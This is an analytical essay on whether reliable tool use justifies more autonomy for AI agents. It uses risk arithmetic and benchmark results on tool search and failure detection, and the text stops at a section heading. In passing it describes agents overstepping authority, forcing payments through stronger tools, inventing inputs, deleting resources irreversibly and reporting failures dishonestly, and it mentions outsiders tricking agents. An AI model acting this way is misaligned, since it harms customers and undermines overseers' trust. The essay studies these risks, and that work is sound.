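# Whether reliable tool use makes it safe to give an AI agent more autonomy

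## The claim and the terms it rests on

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. A language model alone produces only text, but tools let it modify code, update a customer database or move money. These actions can do damage, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person looks at the result.

One argument holds that if an agent reliably finds the right tool and recognises when a tool call has failed, its developers can give it more tools and more autonomy without taking on more risk. This conflates two claims. The first is that reliable tool use is necessary for safe autonomy, so an agent without it should not run unsupervised. The second is that reliable tool use is sufficient, so an agent that has it needs nothing further. Only the first is fairly easy to defend, but the two sound alike, so it is easy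 to mistake evidence that reliable tool use is necessary for evidence that it is sufficient.

### One refund, step by step

A customer might write to an online shop to say that a parcel never arrived and ask for a refund. The shop's software sends the model the message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the fields it needs. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists issuing refunds for a lost order as one of its example tools. An agent's tool catalogue is the set of tools it can call or search.

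The model then outputs either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. For example, it might request a lookup of order 4471. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. The shop's code reads the request, runs the query and returns the order record to the model, with an identifier that links the result to the call. The model outputs a second call to submit the refund. The code pays the refund and returns a confirmation, the model writes the customer a reply, and the loop ends. This loop separates an agent from a model answering a single prompt, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

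Many safeguards act between a model's request to use a tool and the execution of that request. Code can wait for a person's approval, refuse the call or fill in a field itself. OpenAI advises developers whose application already has the order number to leave that field out of the refund tool and have the code supply it. An agent with that tool cannot enter the wrong order number, even if the model performs badly. An agent's error rate therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

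Calls also fail, for example when the payment service is down. The code can then return the error message with a marker that the call failed. The marker is optional, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. For tools that the shop runs itself, the shop's own code has to set it. A failure with an explicit error is a loud failure. A quiet failure is a call that appears to succeed but returns wrong or incomplete content, such as an order record that is a day out of date.

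Tool-use reliability is how consistently an agent picks a suitable tool, calls it correctly, and notices and handles failed calls. An agent that processes a refund correctly once has shown that it can, but it is reliable only if it does so on repeated attempts.

### Authority and autonomy

Reliability in this sense doesn't cover whether the agent should have made the call. Suppose the shop pays refunds only to the original payment method, and the customer paid with a gift card but wants the money on a credit card. The agent picks the refund tool, fills in every field as asked, and the payment goes through. No call failed, but the agent did something the shop forbids. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, singles out this kind of error, in which a call is valid in form but breaks a policy. It happens partly because the rule that applies often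 depends on records the agent retrieves only partway through the conversation.

The agent lacked authority, meaning permission to act, as distinct from the tools that make the action possible. Authority often comes with conditions. Under the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent must list the details of any cancellation, return or exchange and get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the database, even though the tool would work without that confirmation.

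Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and people can grant or withhold it. Some definitions treat it as an ability instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, follows the OECD in describing autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independent of human intervention or guidance. This makes a more reliable agent more autonomous almost by definition, and leaves out the question of whether to let it act alone.

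It also has parts that move separately: the tools the agent holds, the permissions attached to them (read an order or refund it, up to £50 or without limit), how long it runs before anyone looks, and which actions need approval. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, show how far these can come apart. They read the source code of ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rated each one's impact (what it can do, and in what environment) separately from its oversight (how far people direct, approve and observe it). GPT-Academic could run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the local machine, but always consulted its user. AutoTx had only preset tools inside a protected container, and never consulted its user. It is hard to say which of these is "more autonomous", and the answer probably doesn't matter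 much; what matters is which part a developer proposes to change. (The three raters agreed reasonably well about human involvement and poorly about actions, so the ratings of actions deserve less trust.)

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw the boundary a little differently. They count the tools an agent holds as part of its agency, and keep "autonomy" for how far developers design it to act without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs in the background all day without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. Both matter for the argument about tool use, since its conclusion covers more tools as well as less supervision. Their framework has five levels, which they define by the role left to the user. At a shop's refund desk the levels might look like this:

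| Level | The user's role | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and drives the work, with the agent acting only on request | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order or draft a reply |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk keeps the disputed claims and gives the agent the routine ones |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and acts | The agent works through the queue and asks the clerk how to treat an unusual claim |
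| 4 | Approver: steps in for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent settles claims and asks for sign-off above a limit |
| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent settles every claim, and the shop can only watch or shut it down |

The framework's main point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same agent, with the same model and tools, could operate at any of these levels. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

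Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the same separation into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what a system can do and then decide what it may do. Capability sets the highest level of permission an agent can get, and reviewers can choose a lower one if the risk is too high. An agent whose abilities stop at reasoning, planning and tool calling can go no higher than the third of five levels, where people supervise and every action must be approved, reversible or mitigated. So a better score on tool use does not by itself change what an agent may do. Somebody has to decide to give it more autonomy, and the dispute is over whether reliable tool use is a good enough reason to do so.

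### Risk

Whether added autonomy means added risk depends on what goes into the risk. A simple version has three factors:

risk = exposure × probability of a harmful error × severity

Exposure is the number of actions an agent takes in which an error could cause harm, and severity is how much harm an error causes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity when it does, following a 1981 formulation by Kaplan and Garrick. The result is the risk per task, and exposure turns it into a total.

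Suppose a refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and each wrong refund costs £40. A clerk reviews every refund and catches nine errors in ten, so one wrong refund a month gets through and the expected monthly loss is £40. If the shop removes the clerk, the expected loss rises to £400, even though the agent is as reliable as before. This is because the probability in the formula is that of an error doing harm, which depends on the clerk as well as the agent. If the agent then takes on 5,000 refunds a month, the expected loss rises to £2,000. To bring it back to £40 at that volume without a clerk, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.02%.

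Real reviewers may catch less than this clerk does. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers lose interest and start approving actions without checking them. If so, removing them gives up less protection than it appears to. An expected loss also hides rare disasters, since one ruinous error can count the same as thousands of trivial ones.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument for expanding autonomy looks like this:

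1. The agent finds the right tool for the task.
2. It recognises when a call has failed.
3. Harm from agents comes mainly from wrong calls and unnoticed failures.
4. The rates measured for premises 1 and 2 hold when the agent gets more tools and more autonomy.
5. Nothing else about the added autonomy raises risk.

Therefore autonomy can grow without added risk.

Experiments can test the first two premises fairly directly. But premise 2 covers less than it seems to. An agent may recognise that the refund call failed and still tell the customer that the money is on its way, or use a more powerful tool to force the payment through. The argument assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to the failure.

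Premise 3 makes reliability a stand-in for safety, but the word "mainly" leaves it too weak to support the conclusion. If wrong tool calls and unnoticed failures cause nine in ten harms, eliminating them leaves the other tenth, which might include the severe harms or the ones that grow with autonomy.

Premise 4 applies a measurement from one setting to another. Rabanser and colleagues explain that in classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. They argue that nobody can yet state those conditions properly for language-model agents, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that no one listed at design time. Anyone who adds tools is deliberately changing the conditions. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate and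 stop being valid when the agent's tools or environment change. One of their examples of such a change is a new tool that can manipulate a database.

Premise 5 has to rule out every other risk: the missing clerk, the larger number of actions, the valid call that the agent had no authority to make, and the outsider who tricks the agent into making such a call. It looks like the weakest of the five premises. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) links growing independence to new failure modes that static defences cannot address. If that is right, premise 5 is false in general, though it could still hold for particular small steps, such as letting an agent read one more harmless data source.

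The last two premises are also in tension. If the error rate stays constant above zero while the agent takes more actions of the same kind, the expected number of errors rises. A careful advocate would probably make a more modest argument that avoids this problem, which is that an improvement in reliability can offset an increase in exposure. If the rate of harmful errors falls to a tenth of what it was, the shop can let the agent take ten times as many actions of the same severity at the same total risk. But this version requires much more than a high score. It requires an estimate of every factor, and the harmful-error rate has to fall as exposure grows, whereas premise 4 only required it to hold steady.

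### Necessary and sufficient

A bank should not leave a cashier alone with the vault if she cannot count. But counting perfectly is not enough reason to give her the key, because she might be dishonest, might hand the cash to a persuasive stranger, or might not be allowed to open the vault.

The sufficiency reading needs all five premises, plus the unstated one about what the agent does after it notices a failure. The necessity reading needs only a weak version of premise 3, that wrong calls and unnoticed failures are one serious source of harm and that nothing else would catch them in time. It does not need premises 1 and 2 to be true of any actual agent, since it is a claim about what follows when they are false, and it does not need premises 4 and 5 at all.

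The words "nothing else would catch them" limit the claim. An unreliable agent can run unsupervised at little risk in a simulated environment, where its actions have no outside effect. Zheng and colleagues likewise accept that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The claim therefore covers only agents whose actions take effect in the world before anyone checks them, and for those agents it is hard to dispute.

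*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) gives an example of the necessity reading from engineering. It describes a Creator agent that proposes mathematical models of how materials behave under load and an Inspector agent that checks them. Without the check, even Claude Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid models in about one in ten proposals, so the researchers made inspection compulsory instead of letting the Creator decide whether it was needed. The measured failure rate gave them a reason to withhold autonomy. A rate of one in ten thousand would have removed that reason, though there might still have been others.

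### Who holds which position

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, come close to stating the necessity claim. Their fourth recommendation is that reliability requirements should scale with an agent's autonomy. When an agent assists someone, as a coding assistant does, the person reviews its output before it takes effect, so an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. They call reliability "a hard prerequisite for deployment" when the agent's output is the final action, with no such review. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

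They reject the sufficiency claim just as plainly in the paper's impact statement. They warn that developers could game the metrics, and that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds) "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". Organisations that treat a necessary condition as sufficient could also use reliability evaluation to justify premature deployment. They want reliability testing to complement human oversight, sandboxed trials and incident monitoring. Their tests leave out adversarial attacks and use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on how much harm operational failures do, so a perfect score could not establish premise 5.

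Advocates of staged autonomy would give agents wider permissions when their record is good and withdraw them when it worsens. Zheng and colleagues want autonomy to grow in steps that an organisation can reverse. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, bases an agent's authority on current evidence, up to a limit set by whoever authorises the agent, and would reduce that authority when conditions change, even if the agent has not. Both views also consider policy and the consequences of a mistake, so a good record of tool calls is not enough to decide how much autonomy an agent should have.

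Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5, the top level of autonomy, may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and they cite researchers who hold that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues for prioritizing systems in which people and agents work together over full autonomy. Some of its reasons concern reliability, such as models fabricating plausible output, and better agents could weaken those. Another is that existing law does not hold an agent formally accountable for its actions, which would be true even if the agent never made a bad decision.

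## Finding the right tool among many

The shop's refund agent had two tools that are hard to confuse, one to look up an order and one to refund it. But the argument for expansion is about agents that get more tools, and some agents already have access to thousands. So it matters whether accuracy measured on a small catalogue still holds on a large one, which is premise 4 applied to tools.

### Where a selection can go wrong

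Finding the right tool involves recognizing that a task needs one, noticing when none of the available tools fits, choosing among similar tools, filling in the arguments, and putting several calls in an order that works. An agent can be good at some of these and bad at others.

The published error taxonomies mostly describe the later steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brings together 27 papers on how agents fail. One of them, ToolScan, sorts tool-use errors into seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values and badly formatted output. Another scheme has four: choosing the wrong tool or calling tools in an unproductive loop, leaving out or inventing inputs, errors during execution, and misreading the output. Neither has a separate category for calling a tool when the agent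 should not have called any. Yet models seem to be weak there. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, they pick a single function fairly well but do much worse when they must decide whether to call one.

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well agents decide when to use a tool. They took agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, and gave them 158 tools as an alternative to clicking. Human reviewers judged that a tool would make the work more efficient in 250 of the 361 tasks. An agent got credit for a task only if it completed it and its choice of whether to use a tool matched the reviewers' judgment. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored only 36.3%, mostly because the tasks were hard. It completed 43.3% of them, and its choice matched the reviewers' judgment in about five in six of those.

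Noticing that no tool fits matters more for safety, because an agent that doesn't notice makes a wrong call instead of stopping. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. The task required a direct message to a colleague, but GPT-4.1 found a tool for posting to a channel, so it posted there and tagged the colleague. Similarly, when a request leaves out a value that the tool requires, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking, according to a study that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise. At the refund desk, an agent could invent an order number, and if that number existed, the shop would refund a stranger.

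Large catalogues also contain many near-duplicate tools. TheMCPCompany's catalogue has one tool for sending a message to a room and another for sending it to an individual. It also has separate tools for searching everything on the code-hosting service GitLab and for searching only its issues. Some near-duplicates may also be more powerful than the task requires.

Calling tools in the right order also gets harder, because many tools need another tool's output. To create a virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, an agent first has to create the disk and network interface that the machine will use. Some Azure tools take up to 39 arguments. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 often identified such dependencies in advance. It would find the tool for sending a message, identify that the tool needed a username, and search for a way to look one up. GPT-4.1 more often called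 the tool first and searched for what was missing only after getting an error.

### How an agent searches a large catalogue

The simplest way to offer tools to a model is to put every description in its input, but this quickly makes the input very long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models read, before the user had asked for anything. Descriptions of many thousands of tools do not fit at all, so the agent has to search for the tools it needs.

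TheMCPCompany shows how this works. It simulates a software company whose services offer 18,505 tools, almost 17,000 of them from Azure. The agent reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. It sees only two special functions, one that searches the catalogue and one that calls whatever the search turns up, besides a few general tools such as Python. A search has five steps:

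1. An embedding model converts each tool's description into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The agent writes a query, such as "send a message to a user", and the same embedding model converts it into a vector.
3. The software compares the query's vector q with each tool's vector t by computing the cosine of the angle between them, (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖). The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little to do with each other.
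4. It returns the descriptions of the k tools with the highest cosines.
5. The model chooses one of them and fills in its arguments, or searches again with a different query.

The search can leave out the right tool at step 4, and the model can pass over it at step 5. Much depends on how the query is worded at step 2. *Dynamic ReAct* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) first used the user's message as the query. A request to list the unsubscribe links in an inbox mostly brought up tools from marketing services, several of which list people who have unsubscribed from a campaign. A request to monitor Twitter and record the results in Google Sheets brought up Twitter tools but none for Sheets. Having the model break the request into separate queries works better. In TheMCPCompany, searching with the task description found only 16.2% of the required tools among the first 20 results. GPT-4.1,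 writing its own queries, found 44.9% while looking at fewer tools.

### What happens to accuracy as the catalogue grows

*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of how catalogue size affects tool choice. It used 500 requests, each with one correct tool, which the model saw among randomly chosen others. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each picked the correct tool about 98% of the time from 10 tools, 92% to 94% from 50, and about 88% from 100.

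The change is clearer in the error rate than in the success rate. Going from 10 tools to 50 roughly quadrupled the error rate, from about 2% to between 6% and 8%. In the risk formula, this raises the probability of an error about fourfold even if the agent takes no extra actions. Not every wrong pick does harm, since many tools only read data.

Laddha and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash still larger tool catalogues. It scored 87.4% with 500 tools, hardly worse than with 100, and 65% with 2,000. The trend in the earlier results was a poor guide to these scores. It suggested a loss of about ten points for each tenfold increase in tools, which would have meant roughly 81% at 500 tools and 75% at 2,000.

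These percentages could be too low or too high for current agents in real use. The three models tested are small, cheap models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better. A language model wrote the requests in five styles, and one style names the correct tool outright, which makes the test easier than real use. On the other hand, the test accepts only one answer, and the random sample of other tools may include one that would have done the job equally well. Some apparent errors could therefore be valid choices, and there would be more of these in a larger catalogue.

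OSWorld-MCP supports the same conclusion with a stronger model. Its agents normally saw only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. The model seems to have responded mostly by using tools less, and on tasks where a tool would have helped, its rate of successful tool use fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. Using tools less is a fairly benign failure for safety. The five-point drop is also somewhat uncertain, because shuffling the order of the tool descriptions alone changed accuracy by 2.2 points.

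In TheMCPCompany, the comparison is between searching all 18,505 tools and receiving a small hand-picked set that is enough for the task. Over 175 office tasks, scored partly on partial credit, the six models lost 8.4 points on average when they had to search. The spread was large:

| Model | Score with hand-picked tools | Score with search | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 2.1 |
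| o3 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.4 | 48.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57.3 | 48.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.8 | 37.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.3 | 32.1 | 17.2 |

GPT-5-mini scores about five points below GPT-5 with hand-picked tools and twenty points below it with search. A developer who compared them on a small catalogue would have badly underestimated the difference. GPT-5 scored highest with search and also lost the least. All six models date from 2025, so the penalty may well have shrunk since then for the strongest models.

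Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also looked at tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given hand-picked tools but failed when it had to search for them. Failed searches explained fewer of these failures than one might expect. In a third of the failures, the agent departed from its instructions after finding a tool that seemed relevant, as with the channel message. It also often found the correct tools but ignored details of the task, for example by deleting only some of the repositories when asked to delete all of them. The researchers suspect that searching fills the model's input and makes it follow instructions less well. If so, a larger catalogue can make an agent perform worse even when it finds every tool it needs.

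None of these scores measures how much damage the failures did. During the Azure tasks, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which can't be undone, and the benchmark counts that like any other failure.

Adding tools can also improve performance. In OSWorld-MCP, OpenAI's o3 completed 8.3% of tasks by mouse and keyboard alone and 20.4% with tools, and in TheMCPCompany agents with hand-picked tools scored almost 14 points higher than agents with a web browser. Premise 4 requires that the old error rate still apply after the expansion, and these experiments contradict it. The rate can rise or fall, by an amount that depends on the model, the task and how similar the new tools are to the old ones. The developer therefore has to measure it again after each expansion, on the catalogue that the agent will use. Feng and colleagues' proposal that autonomy certificates lapse when an agent's tools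 change looks sensible for this reason.

### Why a high hit rate can mean little

Developers of tool search often report a hit rate, the share of requests for which at least one suitable tool appears among the k tools shown. The hit rate can be high even if the search is useless.

Suppose a catalogue has 58 tools, of which 4 suit the task, and the search shows 20. If it picked those 20 at random, it would miss every suitable tool only if all four were among the 38 that it left out. The chance of that is

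38/58 × 37/57 × 36/56 × 35/55 ≈ 0.17

So a random list includes at least one suitable tool about 83% of the time. Even a search with a 90% hit rate is barely better than choosing tools at random here.

Repantis and colleagues, a group at Meta, proposed a correction for this in May 2026. Their measure, Bits-over-Random, compares the observed hit rate with the rate that chance would give:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand), where P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

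Here N is the number of tools in the catalogue, R the number that suit the task and K the number shown, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional bit means twice as good. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, every list length has a maximum score:

| Tools shown, out of 58 | Chance that a random list has a suitable tool | Maximum score |
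|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

A 90% hit rate is about 1.5 bits better than chance with 5 tools shown, but only about 0.12 bits better with 20. As a rule of thumb, almost no advantage over chance is possible once (tools shown × suitable tools) / catalogue size reaches 3 to 5, because a random list then includes a suitable tool at least 95% of the time. In a small catalogue with several suitable tools, showing only a few tools is enough to reach that range. Repantis and colleagues therefore advise developers to show fewer tools.

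However, their evidence that long lists do harm comes from documents rather than tools. They had a model classify internet newsgroup posts, giving it either 10 or 100 retrieved posts to work with. Going from 10 to 100 raised the hit rate from about 95% to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure comes from only 50 queries. They say their prediction for tools still needs testing on complete agents.

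The measure also describes only the search, not the agent's final choice. Showing all 58 tools scores 0 bits because nothing has been filtered out, but the model can still choose well from the full list. The small models in HumanMCP picked the one correct tool out of 50 more than 90% of the time. Correcting the final choice for chance in the same way can raise an agent's score even as it makes more mistakes. With 10 tools, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about ten times as often as a random guess (3.3 bits), and its error rate was 1.6%. With 2,000 tools, it was right about 1,300 times as often as a random guess (10.3 bits), but its error rate was 35%. Correcting for chance helps a developer check whether a search is useful, but deciding whether to let an agent act alone requires the plain error rate, because a wrong choice affects customers the same way however hard the choice was.

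Hit rates have another weakness when a task needs several tools, since finding one of them counts as a hit. Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested embedding search on 121 tools and 140 requests. With three tools shown, the hit rate was 97.1%, but the search had found only 59.6% of the relevant tools. (With three places and sometimes more than three relevant tools, it could not have found them all.)

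*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often a search returns every tool a request needs. Across 7,961 requests, five search methods returned all the needed tools in the first ten results for 58% to 67% of requests that needed one tool, but for only 8% to 17% of those that needed four or more. An average over all requests obscures this drop because more than half of them need only one tool.

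Zhang then had an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 60 tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps, using only the 16 tools that the best search method had returned. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where these included every tool it needed, and on 2 of the other 39. When Zhang supplied the correct tools for those 39, the agent completed 26, so most of the failures came from missing tools rather than from the tasks being harder. However, this agent could not search again, so a missing tool was more damaging than it would be for an agent that can, like the one in TheMCPCompany.

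### The reply that search keeps the list short

An advocate of expansion could accept all of this and still argue that catalogue size no longer matters much, because a model with search never has to look through all 18,505 tools. In TheMCPCompany, the model looked at between 14 and 26 tools per task on average, and on this view it would look at about as many if the catalogue doubled. Accuracy measured on short lists should therefore hold for large catalogues too.

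The evidence partly supports this. GPT-5 lost only 2.1 points by having to search, and in HumanMCP an embedding search that passed on ten candidates raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 65% to 76% on 2,000 tools. But the same model scored 98% when it saw ten tools in the first experiment. The search left out the correct tool about one time in eight, which accounts for a good part of the gap. When the correct tool was on the list, the model still chose another one about 13% of the time, compared with under 2% for ten tools drawn at random. This is presumably because a search returns the tools most similar to the request, which are the easiest to confuse. A larger catalogue contains more of these, so choosing among ten candidates can get harder as the catalogue grows. It also gives an outsider more places to plant a misleading description.

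Shortening the list further also has a drawback, because the right function is left out more often. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) pooled 370 functions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, choose one for each of 120 requests. The model chose from either a fixed list of five or a list whose length varied with the request and averaged 2.2. When the right function was on the list, Sonnet chose it 87.1% of the time from five and 93.1% of the time from the shorter lists. This comparison overstates the benefit of the shorter lists, because they tended to include the right function when the request was easy. On the 78 easiest requests, where every list included it, the difference was only about one percentage point. Across all 120 requests, including those where the right function was missing from the list, Sonnet did slightly better with the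 fixed list of five, choosing correctly 73.3% of the time compared with 71.7% for the shorter lists.

So a capable 2026 model ended up with the wrong function in more than a quarter of cases. Most of these errors came from a basic keyword search, not the model, and a better search would have prevented some of them. The experiment also forced Sonnet to pick exactly one function even when the right one was missing, as it was for about 16% of requests with the list of five. A deployed agent could decline, search again or ask the user. The safety of search depends largely on whether it does so, which neither this experiment nor HumanMCP measured, since HumanMCP's catalogues always included a correct tool.

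The reply also depends on which model does the searching. Zhang cites a result from GatewayBench, which tests the software that connects agents to large sets of tools. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered task success by 37.6 points where the agent had to discover its tools step by step, and by 11.9 points where it could see them all. A stronger model seems to help more when the agent has to search for its tools, which is encouraging for the newest agents. But an agent could lose much of its accuracy if a company moves it to a cheaper model, even with the same tools.

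The type of task matters at least as much. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a named resource. With the same catalogue and search, each completed only one of seven complex tasks, such as repairing a broken application. The models assumed the most common cause of a fault without checking it, carried out only part of a solution, and often did not test whether the application worked afterwards. Seven tasks are too few for a precise rate, and newer models may do much better on them. But the developer of such an agent could have reported near-perfect tool selection from the simple tasks, and that result would have been little help in predicting how the agent would do on the complex ones.

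## Recognising that a tool call has failed

An agent that always finds the right tool will still make calls that fail, because services go down, permissions expire and databases return old records. Premise 2 is that the agent recognises these failures. A benchmark that records only whether the agent completed its task can't test this, because an agent may miss a failure and complete the task by luck, or recognise the failure and still have no way to complete the task.

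Suppose the shop's payment service is down when the agent submits a refund. A good response has four parts:

1. The agent notices the failure, meaning that it treats the result as a problem.
2. It changes its plan, for example by waiting before it tries again.
3. It recovers, meaning that the correct refund goes through in the end.
4. It reports honestly, so that a customer whose refund has not gone through hears that.

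A single success score combines all four, as does a robustness score that compares success with and without faults. But an agent that notices a failure may still report it dishonestly or choose a worse plan, such as turning to a more powerful tool. If the shop has withdrawn the agent's permission to pay refunds, the agent cannot recover, so an honest report is the best possible outcome, even though a benchmark would count the task as failed.

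### Loud and quiet failures

An agent can notice a loud failure, such as a refund call that returns "503 service unavailable", just by reading the message. A quiet failure is harder to notice. Suppose the agent looks up how much the customer paid, and a faulty cache returns £80 instead of £50. The call returns no error, the number is in the right format, and the agent refunds £30 too much. The agent would notice the mistake only if it compared the £80 with something else, such as the price the customer mentioned in her message.

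An agent sometimes has nothing to compare a tool's output with. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to test agents with injected faults, points out that later tool calls may reveal the true value in time, reveal it only after the wrong value has influenced the agent, or never reveal it. A more careful agent would therefore still miss some of the quiet failures that current agents miss, and the only remedy for some of them is a better tool.

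*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common each kind of failure is. Its data are bug reports and discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use MCP, classified by a language model. Of about 13,800 failures, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results with no error, and 9.7% were results that came late or never arrived. The true share of quiet failures is probably higher than 19.1%, because people can only report failures they notice.

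### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing separately from recovery. The study used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard in which a user makes several requests in a row, in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar settings. Software between the agent and its tools injected a single fault into each faulted trial, and later calls worked normally. There were four faults:

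- a timeout
- a missing tool, which the software reported as unavailable
- a renamed parameter, which made the software reject the call
- a corrupted value, where the call succeeded but returned something plausible and wrong, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing

The first three are loud and the last is quiet. The six models tested formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model (which works through a problem at length before it answers) and a standard model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. They ran 1,920 trials, a fifth of them without a fault. In some of the others, the agent didn't call the affected tool, so the fault never occurred. Dropping these left 1,694 trials. A separate language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem,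 based on the call, the result and what the agent wrote next. It wasn't told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
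| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of quiet ones. They noticed the three loud faults at almost the same rate, even though these call for different responses, so agents seem to be noticing the error message itself.

The bottom row is needed to interpret the others. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. These were not correct reports of ordinary errors, such as a failed login, because Kraishan counted those trials separately. Some may be misjudgments by the model that did the coding. But they mean that part of the 58.8% is probably luck, since an agent that often complains about good results will sometimes complain about a bad one by chance. If these false alarms would have occurred whatever the tool returned, the share d of quiet failures that agents really detected satisfies

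0.588 = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × d

which gives d ≈ 0.44. The same correction reduces loud failures from 91% to 88%. The gap between loud and quiet failures is therefore probably wider than the raw figures suggest.

The recovery rates in the last column also need a baseline. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as the same model had in a fault-free run. But models' output is partly random, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for standard Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.7% for three of the other models. The 60.4% recovery rate after a corrupted value is therefore hardly different from ordinary variation, and it doesn't mean that the fault ruined four tasks in ten. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

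Corrupted values can still cause harm that the measure misses, because it covers only what the agent did to the environment, not what it told the user. For example, an agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to a customer misinforms the customer but leaves the database correct.

Agents reached the expected state 55.6% of the time when they noticed a fault and 55.7% of the time when they didn't. This comparison understates the benefit of noticing, because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed did somewhat better, but part of that advantage arose because the models that noticed more faults were also generally better at recovering.

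Kraishan tested whether a prompt could help the two Claude models notice quiet failures, by adding a line that asked them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. The models noticed 60.6% of quiet failures without the line and 59.6% with it. A short warning did help in an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, but the models in that study judged one output on request, while the Claude models had to spot the problem in the middle of a longer task. One prompt on two closely related models doesn't settle whether prompting can work, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will.

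### A thousand calls

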